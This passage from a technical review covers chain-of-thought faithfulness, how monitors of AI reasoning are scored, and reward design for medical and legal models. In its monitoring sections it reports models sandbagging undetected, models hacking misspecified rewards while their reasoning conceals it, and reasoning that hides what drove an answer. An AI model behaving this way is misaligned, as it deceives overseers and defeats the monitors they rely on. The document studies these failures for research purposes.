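where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

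This example compares two five-step chains of thought for the embolism question. It truncates them after each step rather than each token to keep the arithmetic short. In chain A, the probability of "pulmonary embolism" starts at 0.95 and stays there. In chain B, it starts at 0.25, equivalent to a random guess among four options, and climbs to 0.95.

| Cut after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average (CIR) |
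|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A, probability | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| Chain A, divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Chain B, probability | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | |
| Chain B, divergence | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 | **0.17** |

Chain A did not cause the answer, because the model had reached it before writing the steps. The steps may still be accurate, just as an experienced doctor can recognise an embolism at once and then explain the signs. Xu and colleagues similarly call a chain of thought "decorative" if it doesn't cause the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did.

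Chain B's score depends on where the probability rises as well as how far. If the model added five steps of double-checking with the probability still at 0.95, CIR would fall by half, to 0.09, even though double-checking is good practice. A different chain of thought might consist of filler until its last sentence, "so the answer is B". The probability could stay at 0.25 for four steps and jump to 0.95 at the fifth, giving a CIR of 0.34, twice that of chain B, only because the model copied the letter it had just written. A researcher can control for this by removing any statement of the answer before making the cuts.

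### Whether the reasoning is enough for another reader

Yu and colleagues pair CIR with a second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning. They delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, which predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. A response scores 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ. Agreement means that the chain of thought was complete enough for GPT-4o mini to follow without the question.

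The deletion works by exact match, which is reliable for a number but less so for a diagnosis. If it removes "pulmonary embolism" but leaves "a clot lodged in the lung", the verifier can still infer the answer. Unbalanced answers can also inflate agreement. If 90 percent of the loan applications in a test set end in refusal, a verifier that always predicts refusal will always agree with itself, however vague the reasoning. Giving the verifier the chain of thought from an unrelated application would show how much agreement comes from guessing alone.

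Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, since a chain of thought can score well with important steps missing. A high score does not establish faithfulness, and the hinted response in the embolism case would easily get one. A low score is more informative, because it means even a capable reader could not reconstruct the answer.

### Scoring a monitor

In a monitorability test, another model, called the monitor, reads the chain of thought and tries to detect an influence or a kind of misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a score that Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, also use:

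$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of uninfluenced responses that it leaves alone. Multiplying them keeps class imbalance from inflating the score. Suppose a hint influenced 10 of 100 responses. A monitor that never flags anything is right 90 percent of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flags responses at random with 50 percent probability scores 0.25 on average. A monitor that catches 8 of the 10 influenced responses and correctly clears 72 of the other 90 scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Even then, only 8 of its 26 flags are correct, so a hospital would also need to know how common influenced responses are before relying on it.

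Xiong and colleagues left out cases where the intervention changed the model's behaviour in fewer than 5 percent of instances, because these contain too few influenced responses to score. After further training, their two small models reached best averages of 0.64 and 0.57.

The score assumes that the researcher knows which responses the hint did not influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that experiments of this kind usually cannot establish this. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the hint had no influence, because the hint may have contributed to an answer the model would have given anyway. They therefore leave out the true-negative rate and measure only whether the model mentions an influence often enough. They acknowledge that a model could then earn a perfect score by claiming that everything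 in the record influenced it.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

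The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains the measure as the recall of a monitor that sees only the inputs and the chain of thought. Recall is the true-positive rate, so it has to be read alongside the number of false alarms. The tests concern misbehaviour such as sabotage, and they don't show how often Astra would mention a referring doctor's opinion. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a fall in monitorability doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour.

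### Changing the patient or the law

A counterfactual test changes a detail of the case, such as the patient's sex, and compares the new answer and chain of thought with the originals. The model might reasonably use this detail, unlike a hint.

Xu and colleagues changed ages, swapped sexes, reversed the severity of symptoms and negated findings. In 72.9 percent of cases, the answer stayed the same and the chain of thought did not mention the new detail. The figure was 74.3 percent when they had a model judge whether the reasoning took account of the change in any wording. They take this as their main evidence that medical reasoning is disconnected from the answer.

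That reading is too strong for many of the edits, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. A good chain of thought might not mention a new detail that made no difference, so the 72.9 percent includes sensible omissions as well as failures to notice something important. Some examples are more troubling. When Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B went on writing about the acute form, which is a failure of groundedness.

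Bürger and colleagues provide better evidence, because they first establish that the detail changes the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B records of patients with thyroid disease and sampled at least a thousand responses with and without a given detail. If the model reaches the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when the detail is present and p₀ when it is absent, the detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

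$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if the model is right 50 percent of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, R is 0.2. This means at least one in five correct responses depends at least partly on the patient's sex, and a faithful model's reasoning should acknowledge this at least that often. If only 2 percent of correct responses do, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. Comparing rates also accounts for answers that would have changed by chance, which comparing a single pair of responses cannot do.

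On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and a field about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The models almost never gave either as a reason in their chains of thought. The judge did not count a model as disclosing an influence if it only repeated the patient's details at the start. Sex may be legitimate to consider when diagnosing thyroid disease, but a doctor reading the reasoning wouldn't know that the model had used it.

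Bürger and colleagues included only questions on which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it was not making up reasons for an answer it already knew. They also kept the earlier reasoning fixed and added the patient's sex only at the point where the answer had settled, which produced only about 7 percent of the full effect. The patient's sex therefore mostly affected the answer through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never presented it as a factor. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can be essential to the answer without revealing what influenced it, although the models had at most 31 billion parameters and larger ones may behave differently.

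*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tests whether models' verdicts change when the facts of a legal case stay fixed but the law they must apply changes. Using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the researchers asked models whether a state had violated Article 8 (private and family life), then asked the same about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). The models nearly always named the right article but changed their verdict in only 31 to 59 percent of cases. An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither, so the researchers also assembled cases in which the correct verdicts differ.

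As a neutral control, they reworded the question without changing its meaning. This alone changed 14 to 23 percent of the verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the law was sensitivity to wording. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 30 cases per model. The 31 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 48 percent.

For American cases, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their choice of holding at most 22 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems, because the surrounding text and the candidate holdings stayed the same, and a lawyer could often choose correctly from those without knowing the name of the case.

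### Why the tests disagree

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates three properties that these tests measure. A chain of thought is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt gives no further information about the answer once the chain of thought is known, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A chain of thought can have any one of these properties without the others, so the same model can pass one test and fail another even if both tests are valid. The thyroid diagnoses depended on the written reasoning, but it left out the role of the patient's sex. The hinted embolism response would satisfy another reader, yet the model might have given the same answer with no reasoning.

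The paper also compares two real models. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 percent. One measure of necessity, based on how much the answer probabilities change when the model can't see its chain of thought, ranked the two models in the opposite order. The paper concludes that this measure is biased, and a different measure based on gradients agreed with the acknowledgement rates. But the rankings could also differ because acknowledging a hint and needing the chain of thought are different properties. A hint puts the answer in the prompt, so a model that openly adopts it has little need for its chain of thought. Two models are too few to decide between these explanations.

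The right test therefore depends on what the developer wants to claim. Truncation and CIR can support a claim that the answer depends on the reasoning. To support a claim that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, the developer needs to use hints or counterfactual changes and check that they affected the model.

Comparing training methods also requires repeating the training with several random seeds for each method. Chance affects training, for example through the order of the questions and the rollouts the policy samples, so the same recipe run twice produces two different models. Suppose a model trained with a process reward acknowledges hints 68 percent of the time and one trained without it 62 percent. If repeated runs of a single recipe vary between 60 and 70 percent, the difference could easily be chance. Testing on more questions gives a better estimate for those two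 models, but it can't show whether the reward caused the difference.

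## What rewarding only the answer does to the reasoning

Outcome and format rewards take little compute and are easy to check, so a developer needs a good reason to add a process reward. Neither reward depends on the content of the chain of thought, but both change it, because each update applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. Whether the reasoning becomes more or less valid depends on how much valid reasoning helps the model reach the right answer. Monitorability often improves early in training, but how much depends on the training data.

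### Flawed steps behind correct answers

An outcome reward can favour valid reasoning even though it depends only on the final answer, because valid reasoning usually leads to the right answer more often. Suppose half of a large group of rollouts for a hard dose calculation use valid reasoning, and 90 percent of those reach the right answer, compared with 30 percent of the flawed ones. The mean reward is then 0.6, and the average advantage is +0.61 for valid rollouts and −0.61 for flawed ones.

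On an easier multiple-choice question, the model may recognise the correct answer whatever reasoning it writes. If valid reasoning succeeds 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 80 percent, the average advantages shrink to +0.14 for valid reasoning and −0.14 for flawed. Medical exam questions may often be like this, since Xu and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning hardly improved accuracy on them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a different problem with weak models, whose correct intermediate steps may not lead to a correct final answer often enough for training to favour those steps.

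Rollouts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning get the same reward as valid ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the flawed rollouts are false positives if the developer wants valid reasoning, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

Rollouts with a correct answer but a flawed step can be common. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions to maths problems from 12 open-weight models and asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the earliest error in each. They consulted up to five experts per solution and kept it only if three agreed. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a flawed step was 3.5 percent for grade-school problems, 18.8 percent for a set of harder competition problems, and 32.2 and 51.8 percent for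 two olympiad-level sets. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the last figure.

These "errors" include missing justifications as well as false statements, so some of the flawed solutions may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The experts also disagreed often enough that Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions. They suggest that the results reveal a limitation of rewarding only the final answer. But they tested existing models and did not compare training methods, so the study can show how much flawed reasoning an outcome reward might reinforce but cannot show whether the reward causes more of it.

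*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) provides evidence that rewarding only the answer can also improve the reasoning. It uses a stricter version of a common test that gives a model K attempts at each question. In this version, an attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Training with an outcome reward raised the score for every K tested, up to 1,024.

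That is a real improvement, but the score can rise just because more answers are right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right before training, 30 of them with valid reasoning, and 80 right after training, 56 of them with valid reasoning. With one attempt per question, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.56, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning also rises, from 25 to 30 percent. That share matters more to a doctor deciding whether to trust the reasoning behind an answer that looks right.

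### What valid examples can and cannot teach

Human experts can disagree about whether a reasoning step is valid, but a program can decide this for artificial problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses generated word problems, such as finding the total number of organs that the manatees in a salt marsh have. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check every step of the model's reasoning against the problem.

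Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions that needed up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (longest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, 750 correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In about half of these cases, the checker could not parse the reasoning or found that it used a quantity before defining it. In the other half, the layout and arithmetic were fine, and the checker found the error only by comparing the reasoning with the problem, so a format reward would miss it.

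The answers were often still correct by coincidence. The model used a wrong quantity that happened to equal the right one or that it later multiplied by zero. This is more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22. But a yes-or-no legal question has only two possible answers, so reasoning errors can easily leave its answer unchanged too.

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions copied from unrelated problems. These models still answered 82 percent of problems of familiar length correctly, although all of their reasoning belonged to other problems. The irrelevant reasoning doesn't seem to have helped, since a model trained to answer without reasoning scored 87.6 percent. Both kinds of model did well mainly on short problems. At 15 operations, the models trained on copied solutions scored about 20 percent,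 compared with about 15 percent for always answering zero.

Invalid reasoning can also help a model reach correct answers. When the researchers scrambled the first 30 percent of the sentences in each training solution, the resulting model always began with gibberish, so none of its reasoning passed the checker. It still solved 75 percent of the 15-operation problems, while the model that wrote no reasoning solved 25 percent.

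These results show that a correct answer can be poor evidence of valid reasoning on unfamiliar problems, even after training only on valid examples. They don't show what an outcome reward would do, because all of these models learned by imitating examples (supervised training), without any reward. They also don't measure faithfulness, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge. A model that writes down the wrong quantity may have used it, in which case its reasoning is invalid but faithful.

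### Early gains in monitorability

Rewarding the answer does not reliably make the model depend on its reasoning, since the reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks in experiments by Yu and colleagues. The model might still become more open about what influenced it. Xiong and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train two small models that could already write long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The reward was the task score plus 0.1 times a format reward, so it did not encourage the models to disclose a hint.

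The researchers trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and others on mixtures of these. Instruction-following tasks require the model to meet conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table shows how the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed on tests of science, code and general knowledge, including medical exam questions.

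| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The method exaggerates the contrast between the two periods. Xiong and colleagues calculated the early gain from the best score in the first 300 steps, and measured the later gain from that same score. If scores fluctuate by chance, the best one is likely to be partly luck, which inflates the early gain and reduces the later one. The differences between types of data are more informative, because the same method applies to every row.

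Instruction-following data also helped when the researchers added it last, training models on the other three subjects for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600. This raised the best score by 0.10 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.15 for the smaller model, compared with training without instruction following. The extra training might suit a medical or legal model, but it needs testing, because training the smaller model on instruction following alone substantially reduced its performance on other tasks.

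Monitorability did not consistently improve with performance. On mathematics, the two rose together in the smaller model, but in Qwen3-4B monitorability tended to fall as performance improved. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a higher medical exam score is easier to monitor.

Xiong and colleagues propose two explanations for the gains. The first is that training makes the model's responses less varied, so it settles into a few patterns of reasoning that are easier to monitor. On the medical questions, the smaller model's monitorability was higher at stages of training when its word choice was more predictable (a correlation of −0.82 between randomness and monitorability). The second involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it writes each new token. More monitorable versions of the models attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning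 and while answering, but often attended less to their reasoning when they answered.

Both explanations rest on correlations between versions of the same models. Many things change together during training, so the correlations can't show which change improved monitorability.

The attention result also raises a problem with the test. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that relies more on the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, this measure rose and fell with monitorability on most tests, but the smaller model's results were less consistent, particularly on general knowledge.

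Monitorability also depends on difficulty. In a further experiment on mathematics, the smaller model's average monitorability score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, which it usually got wrong. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, although performance improved slightly. The models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. Clinicians are most likely to want to check the reasoning in hard cases, which is also where *ProcessBench* found the most flawed steps.

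### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Unlike Xiong and colleagues, whose rewards were meant to match the task, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately used mismatched rewards in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. For each of three tasks, they trained two copies of the same model with identical prompts. The control received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other copy a reward for something else. They did this with three open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and repeated each run with three random seeds.

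| Task | Instruction | What the wrong reward favoured | Rollouts that hacked the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Compare two responses fairly | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 93–100% |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 59–67% |

On average, the models trained on the wrong reward hacked it in 87 percent of rollouts. The controls behaved the same way in only 5 percent, mostly by accidentally writing faulty code. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the chain of thought, but not the final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal. It flagged only 18 percent of the hacked rollouts.

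In the writing task, the models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned that they favoured Gemini. In some coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly discuss the prompt's instructions while learning to do whatever earns reward. Training doesn't discourage this, because the reward depends only on the output. When an overlong response is rewarded, the chain of thought before it also becomes more likely, even if it was about obeying the word limit.

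A better monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something to find. GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the older GPT-4.1 mini on writing and coding, where it could detect a long list of planned topics or a bug in a draft, but not on judging. The failure also occurred without an open contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitorability score was 0.19, about the same as the 0.21 with the limit.

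The reasoning still affected the output. Yan and Hewitt took chains of thought from models that had learned to exceed the length limit and gave them to the original models, which had not. The original models then exceeded the limit 85 to 93 percent of the time, probably because the reasoning listed so many topics to cover. As with the thyroid diagnoses in Bürger and colleagues' experiment, the model used its reasoning, but a reader could not easily see what was driving the result.

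### Putting a description of the reward in the prompt

If models mainly discuss what is in the prompt, describing the reward there might make them discuss it. Yan and Hewitt's four-step remedy does this without assuming the developer knows what is wrong with the reward.

1. During the first training run, save responses to 50 separate questions every ten steps, along with their rewards.
2. Choose the five questions whose rewards varied most, show the responses and rewards to another language model, and ask it for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
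3. Add each guess to the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Start training again from the original model. Include the description in the prompt for half of the rollouts, but calculate the update as if it had not been there.

The last step teaches the model to state the goal in its reasoning even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Only half of the rollouts include the description. If all of them did, nearly every chain of thought would state the goal, whether its reward was high or low, and the policy would get no signal that stating it helps.

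After this training, the monitor detected 85 percent of the hacked rollouts, compared with 18 percent before. Some chains of thought included blunt statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". But the models still hacked the reward in 79 percent of rollouts, down from 87 percent, and most of that decrease came from one model on the writing task.

It also caused false alarms among the controls, mainly in the judging task. Human raters had liked the two responses equally, so the correct reward favoured equal scores. The inferred description accurately gave the goal as a tie "regardless of response quality", but a model that repeats this sounds as if it is ignoring the instruction to judge fairly. Other descriptions were wrong. One described the correct coding reward as favouring code that resembled a reference solution, when that reward only checked whether the code passed the tests.

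The description may be most useful before the second training run. If a developer reads that the reward favours Gemini's responses regardless of quality, they can fix the reward instead of training the model to admit the bias. Some descriptions are wrong, so the developer should first score a few test responses to confirm the problem.

### Faulty answer checkers in medicine and law

Yan and Hewitt's rewards were extreme, since two of them were given only for breaking the instructions. A clinical or legal answer checker is more likely to be right most of the time, so their 87 percent does not estimate how often models would exploit one. According to Gupta and Joshi, whether the policy can learn to exploit a checker's errors matters more than how many errors there are. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of maths questions lowered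 a Qwen model's final score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent, although a Llama model's training collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied exploitable errors in the checker by giving full marks to any arithmetic response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the result of running it, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur.

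Checkers that use a language model are especially likely to accept wrong answers. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based maths checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers. Some language-model checkers approve a response containing only a colon. A developer who uses one to match free-text diagnoses should therefore test it with empty, vague and hedged answers before training.

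The answer key can be wrong too. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used set of about 11,000 questions that ask a model to calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes, and programs used them to calculate the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27 percent of the test answers are wrong or can't be calculated from the notes. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) identifies more than 20 errors in the programs.

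Ye and colleagues also measured how such errors affect training by training two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO, one on the original answers and one on answers they had recalculated. On 50 cases that doctors had worked out independently, accuracy rose from 28 percent to 38.4 percent with the original answers and to 51.9 percent with the recalculated ones. The researchers had chosen these cases because the two sets of answers disagreed most, so the gap overstates the typical effect. On 887 test questions, graded against the recalculated answers, the gap was 8.7 points.

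One of the faulty programs counted a component twice in the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by adding scores for eye, verbal and motor responses. Suppose a patient scores 3, 4 and 5. The correct total is 12, but counting the eye score twice gives 15, the score of a fully alert patient. A policy rewarded for answering 15 might learn to count the eye score twice in its reasoning, where a doctor could spot the mistake. Or it might write out the correct sum and then answer 15, as Yan and Hewitt's models reasoned about the word limit and then exceeded it. Ye and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiment can't show which is more likely. Either way, a developer who relies on the chain of thought to expose a faulty answer key may miss the problem.

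*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for surface features that made its responses to legal questions look lawyerly, whether or not they were correct. During training, the reward rose steadily while accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50 to 7 percent. Accuracy fell because the responses became so long that they ran out of space before reaching the answer. The model had not become worse at law, since guessing would score 50 percent on a balanced set of such questions. Someone tracking only the reward would have thought that training was going well.

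Developers therefore need a measure of correctness that does not depend on the reward. Paying doctors or lawyers to check every reference answer would cost too much, but Ye and colleagues used a method that needs far less expert time. They had a language model with search and calculation tools work out each answer five times without seeing the original. They kept the answers on which at least four runs agreed, or three if another run came close, and sent doctors a sample of 50 cases from those where the new and old answers differed most. The doctors agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the old one in 10. But all five runs used the same model, so a mistake it makes consistently would pass the vote, and doctors would see it only if the original answer differed.

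## Building a process reward and checking the judge behind it

A process reward lets a developer penalise a flawed step even when the final answer is right. The developer has to decide where each step ends and how to score it. Scoring is harder, because the methods that need the fewest resources don't measure whether a step is true. The developer also has to test the scorer, because the policy will learn from the scorer's errors.

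### Cutting the chain of thought into steps

The simplest way to divide reasoning into steps is to start a new one at every line break. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an early OpenAI study of step scoring, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) put a marker between the steps of medical reasoning and discarded chains with fewer than three steps or more than nine. Legal reasoning may have natural divisions, such as the four sections that Kang and colleagues require. When a model searches for evidence, each search can count as a step.

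Pan and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the reward for a step arrives at its last token, so one score covers the whole step. Suppose a step in the embolism case reads "recent surgery makes clots more likely, and she had a clot some years ago". The first clause is true and the second is invented, but they share a score. Splitting steps at every clause would separate them, but it would also produce fragments that nobody can judge alone.

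The developer may also need a single score for the whole chain. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, and Yun and colleagues took the lowest. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten, so the longer chain scores lower even though its steps are just as good. The lowest score is 0.95 in both cases. Adding the scores would give 4.75 and 9.5, and a policy could double its reward by splitting each step in two.

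### Matching a step against a known fact

When the correct value for a step is known, a program can check the model's answer against it. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) does this for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether a clinical trial's design could have distorted its result. Guidelines specify the criteria and how individual judgements lead to a final rating, so fixed rules can check each step.

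Few clinical steps come with such a key, and even when they do, differences in wording complicate matching. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *C-MIG* that exact matching is too harsh because it gives no credit to "allergic sinusitis" when the reference is "allergic rhinitis". But sinusitis affects the sinuses and rhinitis affects the nose, and some developers would want to keep them distinct.

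*Med-R³* (2025) bases part of its reward on how similar the model's reasoning is to a reference chain that a commercial model wrote. To allow for different wording, it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. However, two sentences that differ only by "not" can score as very similar, and a sound argument that takes a different route from the reference can score low.

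An exact match is more trustworthy, but it measures only agreement with the listed facts. In the embolism case, a program that checks findings against the record would accept "the clear X-ray proves there is a clot" because the X-ray was clear.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions to competition maths problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, they mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly despite a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They used the labels only up to the first mistake in a solution, so the PRM learned to find where reasoning first goes wrong.

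The researchers tested the PRM by having it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, more than majority voting or a reward model trained on final answers. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The study therefore shows that the PRM could choose well among existing solutions, but not how a policy would behave when trained to maximize the PRM's score.

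A human label is one reader's judgment of a step. In medicine, that reader has to be a doctor, which makes labels expensive, and doctors disagree with each other. Most developers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, describes human annotators and sampled continuations as the two main sources of step labels.

### Counting successful continuations

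The second of those sources needs only an answer key. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To score a step, a model takes the chain up to that point and completes it N times. The score is

$$s = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the correct answer}}{N}$$

A "hard" version gives the step a score of 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. *Math-Shepherd* samples N = 8 continuations per step.

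A false step can score very well, because the score measures how often the model gets the right answer after reading the step. A model that continues from the false step "the clear X-ray proves there is a clot" can still use the surgery, the swollen calf and the low oxygen to reach the diagnosis. If 6 of its 8 continuations end in "pulmonary embolism", the step scores 6/8 = 0.75, and its hard score is 1. The true statement that a clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely might score the same.

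Comparing the score with the success rate before the step helps a little. If the model also succeeds 6 times out of 8 from the question alone, the step has added nothing. But a false step that pushes the model towards the right answer would still raise the success rate.

Multiple-choice questions make this problem worse. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 90 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so nearly every step would pass under the hard version. The soft version may have a similar problem. In tests by Xu and colleagues, damaging the chain of thought barely changed accuracy on medical questions. If models can answer correctly after a damaged step, continuations will not reveal the damage. This is more likely with a stronger model, which can recover from more mistakes.

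Sound steps can also score badly. Yun and colleagues describe a chain of thought about a patient with suspected thyroid eye disease. The first two steps were sound, but the fifth gave the wrong mechanism and the final answer was wrong. Labelling by continuations gave the first two steps low scores because the model rarely reached the right answer from them.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Scoring every step of a 16-step chain takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. The search samples continuations from the middle of the chain. If any succeeds, it moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. For 16 steps, this takes about four rounds, or 32 continuations. But the search assumes that no continuation reaches the right answer from a false step.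 If even one recovered from the X-ray claim, the search would move to the wrong half.

The method can still raise accuracy, which may be enough for a developer who wants more right answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, training with these step scores raised a small model's accuracy on competition maths from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while training with a reward model trained on final answers raised it to 31.3 percent.

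### Asking a judge

A judge can assess the step itself. When it uses a rubric, the reward is usually some average of its yes-or-no answers. The criteria for the embolism case might be that the step cites only findings in the record, that its medical claim is true and that its conclusion follows. The X-ray step would pass the first and fail the other two, for a score of 1/3. To give a dangerous step no credit, the developer has to make some criteria compulsory.

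Rubrics suit medicine because clinicians can write down what good practice requires without scoring thousands of steps. FaithMed, by Zhang and colleagues, applies a rubric to each search and answer. Miao and colleagues object that a policy trained this way inherits the gaps in its judge's medical competence.

Yun and colleagues tried to fill those gaps with retrieved text. They gave a large language model the question, the correct answer, the chain of thought and passages from medical guidelines and literature, and had it mark each step as correct or incorrect. They then trained Med-PRM, an 8-billion-parameter PRM, to predict these marks from the same material minus the correct answer. In one example, a chain of thought contained the false claim that a blockage in a fetus's urinary tract causes too much fluid in the womb, rather than too little. A PRM trained on continuations gave this step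 a fairly high score, while Med-PRM, which had a passage stating the correct effect, gave it a low one.

The researchers also compared three kinds of labels with doctors' judgements of 180 steps. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be perfect.

| Source of the label | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with retrieved passages | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Share of continuations that succeed | 0.64 | 0.34 |
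| Whether any continuation succeeds | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The harder questions were those that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 10 percent of the time. When nearly every continuation fails, the score can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. But the 180 steps came from only six questions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The judge also had access to the correct answer, and it may have marked some steps down only because they led away from it.

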